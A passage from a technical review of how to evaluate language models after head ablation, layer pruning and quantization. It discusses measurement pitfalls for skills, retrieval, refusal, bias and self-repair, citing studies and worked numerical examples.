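Bair and colleagues also filtered out "universal heads", which affect many tasks, and this helps keep the general damage small. Zeroing just one of these heads, in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B, lowered the model's scores by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on the general tests. Its average score for rhyming and producing swear words on request rose by 0.3 points. The model often repeated one sentence of its solution, and answered every MBPP problem with the same function for checking prime numbers.

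The claim that a few heads matter is better supported than the exact list of five. On average, only a third of the top five heads matched those the researchers found by ablating every head separately, though the share rose to about half with 300 evaluations. Two heads account for most of the effect, since zeroing only those two lowers the GSM8K score by about 35 points. Earlier research found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

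Not every skill depends heavily on a few heads. Zeroing the top five heads for code lowered the MBPP score by 11.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 49.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B.

Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate a loss as well as hide one. In two smaller Llama models, zeroing one head lowered scores on MMLU and a test of hazardous knowledge to about 25%, the level of guessing, but left the average score on the other three general tests almost unchanged. Bair and colleagues suspect that such heads handle the format of these questions. A researcher who ran only MMLU might have concluded that the ablation had erased most of the model's knowledge.

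### Checking the steps of a solution

A model's final answer can be right by luck even when its reasoning is wrong. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the ablation of eight heads linked to logical deduction in phi-4. The model still scored 44.6% on ProntoQA and 29.2% on ProofWriter, two sets of logic puzzles, mainly because it guessed an answer after writing an incorrect chain of reasoning. ProntoQA statements are either true or false, so 44.6% is no better than chance.

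A single accuracy figure can also combine several kinds of failure. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) zeroed heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B and had it solve word problems after seeing one worked example. The ablation disrupted the model's ability to handle numbers, keep the example separate from the new problem, and settle on an answer.

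Researchers can score individual steps instead. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studies models that count items scattered through a long text, and tests whether a model names the next item correctly as it reasons. A Qwen model's accuracy fell steadily as the researchers zeroed more of the heads that look up these items. In a Gemma model, zeroing these heads was clearly worse than zeroing random heads from the same layers, but only when the researchers zeroed six or eight.

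Long reasoning can make a model look robust. Bogdan and colleagues ablated "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with 1,920 heads. The intact model solved 64.1% of the problems, and ablating 128 receiver heads did not change this significantly. Ablating 256 receiver heads reduced accuracy to 48.8%, while ablating 256 random heads from the same layers reduced it to 52.7%. The difference between receiver heads and random heads was significant only when 512 were ablated, with accuracies of 27.7% and 37.3% respectively.

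This model lost about 36 points with 512 heads ablated, while Llama lost about 40 with only five. One reason is probably that Bair and colleagues selected heads for their effect on accuracy, while Bogdan and colleagues selected them for their attention patterns. Bogdan and colleagues also suggest that a model has many chances to correct its errors when its responses run to thousands of tokens. A study of such a model should therefore report the length of its solutions, because if the model needs twice as many tokens to reach the same accuracy, the ablation has still impaired it.

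The length limit also matters. Bogdan and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it had not reached an answer within 16,384 tokens. When they excluded those responses, the difference between receiver heads and random heads remained.

### Skills that fail when layers are removed

*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) tested six abilities in four models, each with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, before and after removing whole layers. It removed the layers whose output differed least in direction from their input. The table gives the share of the original score that each model kept.

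| | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers removed | 2 of 16 | 7 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 16 |
| Function calling | 0% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Producing valid JSON | 6% | 4% | 21% | 49% |
| Instruction following | 43% | 20% | 33% | 66% |
| Knowledge, raw | 76% | 57% | 87% | 72% |
| Knowledge, corrected for chance | −5% | 24% | 68% | 9% |
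| Safety, raw | 75% | 80% | 77% | 85% |
| Safety, corrected for chance | 39% | 37% | 29% | 64% |

Knowledge and safety look much sturdier than the other abilities only when their scores are not corrected for chance. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, the knowledge test, and a model that refuses every request or none scores 50% on safety. After the correction, the order in which abilities fail also looks less consistent across models. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, drops from 0.92 to 0.62. The corrected knowledge figures are still unreliable for Llama and OLMo, because the intact models scored only 7 and 11 points above chance. Guessing scores zero on the function calling and mathematics tests, so the collapse of those abilities does not depend on the correction.

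The function-calling scores don't show exactly what the models lost. After pruning, Llama produced a call that a program could parse for only 6% of the prompts, and Qwen for none. An unparseable call is useless to a user, but either model might still have preferred the right function, which a researcher could check by comparing the probabilities of the function names.

Dhoka and colleagues then retrained the pruned models on a mixture of tasks, with answers written by the intact models. This restored most of the function calling in three models but much less of the mathematics:

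| Share of the original score | Llama | Qwen | SmolLM2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, 1 million tokens | 88% | 54% | 93% | 97% |
| Function calling, 4.48 million tokens | 90% | 62% | 77% | 98% |
| Mathematics, 1 million tokens | 38% | 21% | 15% | 21% |
| Mathematics, 4.48 million tokens | 58% | 29% | 34% | 37% |

The recovery is evidence that the remaining layers can support these skills, but not that the skills survived the ablation. The training tasks closely resembled the tests, and the mathematics problems came from GSM8K's training set. After 1 million tokens of retraining, Llama's score for valid JSON reached 149% of the intact model's, so the retraining had taught it something new as well as restoring what it had lost.

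As with knowledge, slow recovery doesn't prove that a skill is gone. Dhoka and colleagues fitted recovery curves to short training runs of up to 300,000 tokens. The curves implied that retraining would restore at most 10% of the original mathematics score in Qwen and 4% in SmolLM2. Both models exceeded those limits when trained for longer.

### Two measures of learning from examples

Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for two different measurements, and the choice between them can decide which heads look important. One is few-shot accuracy. The prompt contains pairs such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", followed by "early:", and the model has to answer "late". The other, which comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), requires no task and measures how much a model's predictions of ordinary text improve as it sees more of that text:

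token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt used both to compare two kinds of heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it, which helps the model continue repeated phrases. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so the prompts no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

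The 2% of heads that scored highest as induction heads overlapped little or not at all with the top 2% of function-vector heads, but the top heads of each type usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. When they ablated induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters fell about as much as with random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. For the token-loss difference, however, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed in larger models.

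This is partly because subtracting one loss from another cancels any increase common to both. Suppose ablating function-vector heads adds 0.30 nats of loss at both the 50th and the 500th token, while ablating induction heads adds 0.05 at the 50th and 0.20 at the 500th. The function-vector ablation does more harm at both positions but leaves the difference unchanged. The induction ablation reduces the difference by 0.15, so it appears to be the only one that matters. An ablation can even improve the score by making early predictions worse.

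*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* provides evidence of this pattern. Kapl, Maile and colleagues trained three models in the 3-billion-parameter class: a standard one, one that gained layers by duplication during training, and one that runs some layers twice. In all three, ablating function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while ablating induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. With 9% of the heads ablated, the loss from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the loss from removing induction heads kept growing with position. In the standard model, removing function-vector heads was still more harmful than removing induction heads even for late tokens, although the token-loss difference ranked them the other way.

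Induction heads also mattered more for few-shot performance in the two unusual models than in the standard one, at least when the researchers ablated many of them. So how much a type of head matters can depend on how the model was built as well as on the measure.

The few-shot comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads by their attention patterns. However, they selected and tested heads on different tasks, so the result isn't just an effect of reusing the same questions.

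A few-shot score measures learning from examples only if the model needs the examples. The combined score in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) includes MMLU, where a model can often answer from memory. Researchers can check for this by running the same prompts with the answers in the examples shuffled. If the ablated model does equally well on both versions, its score is weak evidence of whether it can still learn from a prompt.

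### Retrieval from long documents

To test retrieval, researchers usually hide a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and ask about it. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence saying that the best way to enjoy San Francisco in good weather is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. They scored each attention head by the share of the needle's tokens that it copied. They counted a head as copying a token if it attended most strongly to that token in the needle when the model wrote the same token.

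Only about 3% to 6% of attention heads copied more than a tenth of the needle. When the researchers disabled the heads that copied the most, a Llama-2 model recommended going to the beach. This answer was fluent and plausible, so only comparing it with the document shows that the model had not used the needle. With fewer heads disabled, the model's answer included the sandwich but left out the park, so a test should record partial answers separately from invented ones.

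A short-answer test can miss this damage. When Mistral-7B-Instruct gave only an answer, disabling its retrieval heads hardly changed its scores on MMLU, GSM8K and MuSiQue (questions that combine facts from several paragraphs). Its scores dropped significantly when it reasoned first, because it lost track of information in the question. Some of this difference may be a floor effect, since a model of this size solves few GSM8K problems without writing out its reasoning.

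Researchers also need to check whether disabling random heads causes losses as large. In *DeCoRe* (2024), the factual accuracy of a Llama model's summaries fell as the researchers disabled more retrieval heads, with a correlation of −0.93. For random heads the correlation was −0.94, though the results varied a lot. A correlation measures how steadily a score falls, not how far, so these two figures can't show which heads matter more.

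Copying scores can also miss relevant heads. A document might say that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question might be who has been to Paris. A head that helps answer it may attend to "Eiffel Tower" while raising the probability of "Yuki", so it copies nothing. The best head's copying score was 0.97 on the standard needle test but 0.03 on NoLiMa, which consists of such questions.

Gema and colleagues therefore scored heads by their output. For each position in the document, they calculated how much the head's output from that position raised the score of the right answer. They added up the contributions from the needle and subtracted the average total for equally long stretches of other text. In their illustration, at one step of an answer, a 12-token needle contributes 4.7 and an average 12-token stretch elsewhere contributes 0.23, a difference of about 4.5. The head's score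 is the average difference over all the answer steps, which is 3.8 in this example.

They call their intervention mean ablation, but it is milder than overwriting the head's output. They replaced the head's query, the vector that determines where it attends, with an average. The head still read from the document and wrote to the residual stream, but its attention no longer depended on the query the model had computed.

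In Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 heads with the highest scores reduced the NoLiMa score from 0.401 to zero. Ablating the 50 heads with the highest copying scores reduced it to 0.292, and ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating the first set of heads also reduced accuracy on MuSiQue from 0.55 to 0.08, and on BABILong, where the model has to follow an object through a story, from 0.62 to 0.20.

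One objection is that the result is circular. Gema and colleagues chose heads that raise the score of the right answer, so removing them was bound to lower it. They responded by ablating the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as raising the right answer's score mainly from text outside the needle, and performance hardly changed. This control only partly answers the objection, because a head also gets a negative score if it reads the needle and lowers the right answer's score. Removing such a head should help the model. The losses on MuSiQue and BABILong are stronger evidence, since the researchers did not use those tests to choose the heads.

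The evidence that other abilities survived is also incomplete because the control questions, such as "What is 47 + 23?", are short, while the NoLiMa prompts contain 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The ablation might have damaged the model's ability to process long prompts in general. Placing the same sum at the end of a NoLiMa document would test this. Gema and colleagues also did not measure fluency, so a score of zero could mean well-written wrong answers or broken text.

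The results also varied across the six models tested. On MuSiQue, the copying heads mattered more than the newly identified ones in two Gemma models and one OLMo model. Ablating the copying heads slightly improved BABILong scores in three of the six models. A model that passes one retrieval test after an ablation may therefore fail another, so researchers should include both questions that repeat the document's wording and questions that don't.

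*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) reports a practical use for such ablations. Models trained to prefer their own answers to those of a copy without retrieval heads became better at working with long documents.

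## Testing whether safety behaviour survives

After an ablation, a model may still write well and solve problems but respond differently to harmful requests. General tests rarely reveal this change, because few of their prompts call for refusing, correcting a false belief or admitting that the question can't be answered from the text. Average KL divergence on ordinary prompts misses it for the same reason.

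Safety behaviour can also depend on small differences, since the first few tokens of a reply often determine whether the model refuses. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) shifted the weights of Llama-3.2-3B by half the rounding error of 4-bit quantization. The model's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get round refusals, fell by 5.8 percentage points. A perplexity check would probably have missed this change, because the average loss on replies to harmless prompts rose by only 0.005 nats per token.

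### Refusal can fall while quality holds

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) is the most direct test of whether quality scores can stand in for safety tests. It examines 51 combinations of model and number format. These are six models in up to seven versions of GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, and 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ. The quality scores measured how coherent the answers were and how closely they matched reference texts. The safety tests measured refusal, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

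Kadadekar calls a version a "hidden danger" if its refusal of harmful requests falls by at least 10 points while its quality improves or stays within 2 points of the original's. Nine versions met this definition, including 7 of the 11 made with AWQ or GPTQ. BERTScore, in the third column, measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference text.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal |
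|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, about 3 bits | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, about 2 bits | +2.39 | −12.27 |

An engineer who tested safety only when quality had dropped would have approved all nine. The gains of more than 8 points are suspicious, because rounding a model's weights should not make its answers much better. The higher BERTScores may be due to a change in the answers' length or format.

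Kadadekar had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of them, and none of the nine versions changed category. They agreed much less on truthfulness, at 73.8%.

The exact size of the falls is less certain. The figures in the table appear to come from a phrase matcher that the study also used to count refusals. According to the first judge, refusal changed by at most 51.36 points in any GPTQ version and by at most 8.18 in any 3-bit GGUF version. By that measure, the 3-bit Llama would not meet the 10-point threshold. The damaged models began their refusals in more varied ways, so the phrase matcher may have missed some.

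Kadadekar also compared each quality score with each safety score, and all 36 pairs were positively related in some models and negatively related in others. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 97% of pairs would split this way if a coin toss decided the direction in each of the six models. The result is consistent with no stable relationship between quality and safety, but it doesn't show a trade-off between them.

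By the judge's scores, refusal changed by no more than 2.73 points in any of the 16 GGUF versions with roughly 5, 6 or 8 bits per weight. The study covers only models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and single-turn prompts in English. It has one author and uses no human labels.

Llama-3.2-3B refused less after GPTQ in Kadadekar's tests, but in Kaya's its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.2 points. The two sets of tests used different prompts and scoring, and the rounding errors also differed. Kaya found that the direction of a shift depended on the pattern of these errors, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also notes that compression can either weaken or strengthen refusal.

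### Replies that a refusal count misreads

The simplest way to score refusal is to search replies for phrases such as "I can't help with that". Another way is to count as safe every reply that doesn't provide harmful content. Both methods can give wrong scores when an ablation has damaged the model's language or changed its wording.

A broken model may produce gibberish, which contains nothing harmful but isn't a refusal. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) therefore had a judge score safety and coherence separately. They tested LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which takes both images and text, on 420 harmful inputs.

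| Version | Coherent refusal | Incoherent reply | Coherent compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| Wanda, 30% of weights removed | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| Wanda, 50% of weights removed | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

With half the weights removed, the model refused far less often, and more than a fifth of its replies made no sense. Compliance also fell by 4.9 points, so the model would have looked slightly safer on a test that counted only compliance. Quantization did much less damage, although the model had refused only 39% of harmful inputs to begin with.

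An ablated model can also keep refusing in different words. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, ablated 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B and compared its replies to 520 harmful requests before and after. The type of reply changed for 80% of the requests. In 57% of cases, the model replaced its standard refusal with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical, followed by a discussion of the consequences. Liu and colleagues classified only three replies as compliance, and all three included disclaimers. A test that only looked for standard refusal phrases could have made it seem that the model had largely stopped refusing.

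However, the paper's results depend on how it classified replies. In a smaller test with replies of at most 60 tokens, it classified the replies to 12 of 14 previously refused requests as compliant after the same ablation. The two tests used different prompts, but their results differ too much to accept either figure without reading the replies.

Punctuation can cause a phrase matcher to miss refusals. The matcher that Dhoka and colleagues used at first missed refusals in which Llama wrote words such as "can't" with a curly apostrophe.

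Disclaimers cause the opposite error, because a reply may open with a warning and then provide the harmful content. The judge instructions in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) count such a reply as an answer, not a refusal. But a reply that doesn't refuse can still be harmless. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes models that learned to give safe information and suggest alternatives where an outright refusal would be less useful. Refusal and harm therefore need separate labels, as in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026).

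Short length limits make both labels less reliable. In one of Kaya's stress tests, the judge labelled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, while Kaya, who did the human labelling, labelled 38.3% harmful. Most of the replies hit the 128-token limit, often just as the model was starting to comply. The judge usually counted a reply only if it contained the harmful content itself, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. Across the three models in the study, the judge and Kaya disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that were cut off and 12.9% of the rest.

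The measured damage also depended on the choice of labels. 4-bit quantization raised the rate of harmful replies in this test by 6.2 points according to the judge's labels, and by 19.4 points according to the human labels (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4).

### A test with two sides

A score based only on harmful requests, or only on harmless ones, rewards a model for always doing the same thing. Suppose researchers give 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones to each of four models, one intact and three ablated. The counts below are invented.

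| Model | Harmful: refused | Harmful: complied | Harmful: incoherent | Harmless: answered | Harmless: refused | Harmless: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90 | 10 | 0 | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Version A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Version B | 30 | 5 | 65 | 25 | 5 | 70 |
| Version C | 79 | 21 | 0 | 99 | 1 | 0 |

Version A refuses every request, which makes it useless, but it is the best of the four if we count only refusals of harmful requests. Version B is mostly incoherent, but it also looks safer than the intact model because it complies with only five harmful requests.

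A balanced score averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered. The intact model scores 89%, while version A scores 50% and version B 27.5%, so the measure shows the problems with both versions. But version C also scores 89%, even though it complies with twice as many harmful requests as the intact model, so researchers need to report both rates.

A single safety score can be misleading. One of the methods that *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) compares produced no unsafe replies, but it also refused every harmless prompt. Dhoka and colleagues' intact Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones, for a balanced score of 73%. After pruning and one form of retraining, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Its balanced score fell only to 72%, although it had lost almost half its refusals of unsafe prompts.

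Truthfulness and bias need two sides as well:

| Part of the test | Prompts | What counts as success | What a one-sided score would reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Direct requests and known jailbreak prompts | A coherent reply without the harmful content | Refusing everything |
| Harmless look-alikes | Requests such as how to kill a Python process | A coherent, useful answer | Complying with everything |
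| Truthfulness | True and false claims, with and without pressure from the user | Accepting what is true and correcting what is false | Contradicting every user |
| Bias | Questions that the text settles and questions that it doesn't | The right answer where there is one, and "unknown" where there isn't | Always answering "unknown" |

The judge should also score every reply for coherence, including replies to harmless prompts. For the first two parts, researchers can start with XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble unsafe requests.

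Testing on look-alikes, which are harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, can change how we interpret a result. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original, but it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the look-alikes. Its refusals of plain harmless requests hardly changed. The copy had become more cautious about jailbreak-style writing without getting better at recognising harm.

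An ablation can also reduce a model's refusals of harmless requests while largely preserving its refusals of harmful ones. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested an ablation meant to stop models refusing harmless requests. Afterwards, Llama-2-7B answered 65.6% of a difficult set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 14.8%. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.6% to 5.4% on one set and from 3% to 5% on another, while its MMLU score and perplexity barely changed. Across all five models in the study, compliance with harmful requests was at most 6.1% after the ablation. This is good evidence that refusal of harmful requests mostly survived for these prompts, though the small increases in compliance deserve a larger test.

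An ablation can improve one aspect of truthfulness while worsening another. Liu and colleagues ablated 20 neurons in Qwen3.5-2B, which gave in to a user's objections on 36.7% of 30 questions before the ablation. Afterwards it never gave in, but it was also less likely to correct a false claim in a single exchange. A test that measured only resistance to pressure would have missed this decline.

### Bias after pruning and quantization

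Social bias is easiest to measure with questions that the text doesn't answer. For example, a passage might describe a young man and an old man trying out a new phone, followed by a question about which of them struggled with it. If the passage doesn't include that information, the model should choose "unknown". BBQ, a benchmark of such questions, lets researchers count how often a model chooses the stereotyped answer instead. A model guessing at random would choose each of the three options 33.3% of the time.

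In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) ran three models on 12,148 of these questions, five times each before and after pruning. The table shows the results of removing half the weights with Wanda. The last column covers questions on which the intact model never chose the stereotype in five runs, and gives the share on which the pruned model chose it at least once.

| Model | Rise in perplexity | Stereotyped answers before | Stereotyped answers after | Previously unbiased questions affected |
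|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 46.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 27.6% | 14.9% | 14.4% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.5% | 28.2% | 51.9% | 41.1% |

Perplexity was a misleading guide to changes in stereotyped answers. It rose sharply in the two models whose overall rate of such answers held steady, but barely changed in Mistral, where that rate nearly doubled. Guessing can't explain Mistral's final rate, which is far above the 33.3% expected by chance.

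With 70% of their weights removed, models gave at least one stereotyped answer to between 47% and 59% of the questions they had previously answered without bias. Rath and Maliakkal describe these as new biases, but in Gemma they may result from guessing. The pruned Gemma chose the stereotype 33.2% of the time, "unknown" 33.7% of the time, and the remaining option 33.1% of the time. A model that guessed at random on each run would choose the stereotype at least once in five runs on 87% of questions. Researchers can separate bias from guessing by reporting how often the model chooses each of the three options.

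Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B at several levels of precision in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, a companion study of quantization. Of the questions that the models answered without bias before quantization, 0.1–0.9% drew a stereotyped answer at 8 bits, 2.2–5.6% at 4 bits and 6.0–21.1% at 3 bits. Averaged over the models, "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% at full precision to 63.1% at 3 bits.

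Perplexity was again a poor guide to which model had changed most. At 3 bits, it rose by 27.5% in Qwen and 10.2% in Mistral, but 6.0% of Qwen's previously unbiased questions were affected, compared with 17.7% of Mistral's. According to the abstract, perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits in all three models, but the increases in the paper's table range from 2.8% to 10.5%. The claim that perplexity did not reflect the 4-bit damage therefore holds better for Mistral than for Phi.

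Starting from unbiased questions also can show only increases in bias, since a question with no stereotyped answers can't improve. On questions where the intact models almost always chose the stereotype, the 3-bit versions chose it 70.6% of the time, down from 95.8%. Bias still increased overall because many more questions started out unbiased.

The balance between answers that become biased and answers that become unbiased can vary between social groups. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that answers changed mostly where the model had been uncertain. Pooled over all the quantized models, about as many answers changed in each direction, so the overall bias score could stay the same. In a single model, the changes for one group could go mostly in one direction. Some groups were small, though. One of the largest imbalances came from only 32 questions,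 with an interval of about 9 to 47 percentage points.

Neither of Rath and Maliakkal's studies included questions whose answers were in the text, so a model that always answered "unknown" would have scored perfectly on their tests. This doesn't undermine the increases in bias they found, but it means a low stereotype rate after an ablation isn't enough to show that fairness survived.

### Telling a shift from ordinary variation

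Some replies change category after almost any disturbance. Kaya's 8-bit copies had nearly the same average loss as the originals, but the judge's label changed for 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts in the stress test. The changes went in both directions and roughly cancelled out. So if an ablated model answers a handful of requests that the intact model refused, that is weak evidence that the ablation damaged refusal.

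A paired comparison accounts for this by giving both models the same prompts and counting the changes in each direction. Of 400 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit Llama stopped complying with 54 and started complying with 13. Compliance fell by a net 41 prompts, or 10.3% of the prompts, and a split this uneven would be very unlikely if both directions were equally probable.

Researchers also need enough prompts to rule out a meaningful loss before they claim that refusal survived. If an ablated model complies with none of 100 harmful requests, its true compliance rate on similar requests could still be about 3%. Kaya set a margin of 5 points in advance and counted two versions as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the difference fell inside it. By the judge's labels, the 4-bit copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B met this standard in the stress test. Llama's shift on jailbreak prompts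 shows that passing one safety test doesn't guarantee passing another.

Tests of safety behaviour need random controls as much as tests of skills do. Kaya applied six random disturbances to Llama's weights, each as large as the 4-bit rounding error. Compliance with jailbreak prompts changed by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, with an average of −1.1, so one disturbance alone would have been a poor control.

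Elluru and colleagues used such controls to test 30 components that seemed important for refusal. They had identified these by copying activations between runs on harmful and harmless inputs and measuring the effect on the model's tendency to refuse. The intact model gave a coherent refusal to 39.0% of harmful inputs. Removing half the weights in the 30 components lowered this to 32.5%, while doing the same to ten random sets of equal size lowered it to an average of 32.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Damaging the components that seemed important therefore reduced refusal about as much as damaging random ones.

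## When other components compensate

A model can pass every test described so far even after losing a component it normally uses, because other components may partly compensate. Researchers call this self-repair.

### Two interchangeable heads

Suppose a model answers 95% of a set of questions correctly. Either of two heads, A and B, can supply the information it needs, and a third head, C, makes a small contribution of its own.

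| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | – |
| A | 94% | 1 |
| B | 94% | 1 |
| C | 92% | 3 |
| A and B | 40% | 55 |

A researcher who ablates one head at a time will rank C first and dismiss A and B. Adding the separate effects of A and B predicts 93% accuracy with both ablated, but the actual accuracy is 40%. Ablating B lowers accuracy by 1 point when A is intact and by 54 points when A is already ablated, so B's importance depends on whether A is working.

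These figures could mean that both heads are active on every question and either one is enough, or that B contributes almost nothing until A is missing. Accuracy alone doesn't show which is true.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known real case is GPT-2 small's completion of sentences about Mary and John. Three "name-mover" heads attend to the right name and copy it into the answer. The researchers who first mapped this circuit found that when they ablated these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to do more of the same work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the margin between the right name's logit (its raw score before softmax) and the wrong name's. In the intact model, the right name led by 2.57.

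| Heads zeroed | Fall in margin |
|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 1.30 |

Ablating the eleven heads one at a time produces falls that total 0.67, about half the fall from ablating them together. With all eleven ablated, the model still chose the right name 71% of the time.

Gong and colleagues also calculated each head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the margin, excluding its influence on later components. Removing the name movers took away a direct effect of 2.52. The direct effect of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39. The known backup heads therefore supplied only about half of the compensation, and the rest came from the other heads, which as a group had favoured the wrong name before the removal.

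The researchers who mapped the circuit guessed that models learn this behaviour from dropout, which would favour models with backup components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that dropout isn't necessary. They took a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout and ran it on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They resample-ablated one whole layer at a time and compared the direct effects of all the other layers before and after.

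In examples from McGrath et al. (2023), when one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's most probable token, also lowered it less after the ablation. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

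McGrath and colleagues distinguish these responses with a simple model. Suppose an early layer adds 1 to a score and a later layer cancels it by subtracting 1. Ablating the early layer also stops the subtraction, so the total is 0 before and after. Suppose instead that the later layer adds nothing while the early one works, and adds 1 when it doesn't. The total is then 1 before and after. Neither ablation has a measured effect, but only in the second case does the later layer replace a useful contribution.

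### Measuring self-repair in single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour when ablating single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens from the training data of the Pythia models. They defined it as a difference:

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score. Ablating it removes that 0.5, but the score falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

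They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so the right token's score rose after the ablation. The definition covers only a head's direct effect, so it misses most of the effect of heads that work mainly by passing information to later heads.

Some of this repair happens without any other head or neuron changing its output. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the ablated head supplied 0.5 of that, and the rescaling adds 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

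Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. The amount depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, they examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The residual stream shrank on 91% of these tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. They suggest either holding the LayerNorm scale fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

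They also found neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head has written, as the late MLP blocks in the Chinchilla model did. If a head adds 1 to a score and a neuron then subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this self-repair, but they differed between prompts. For one head, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

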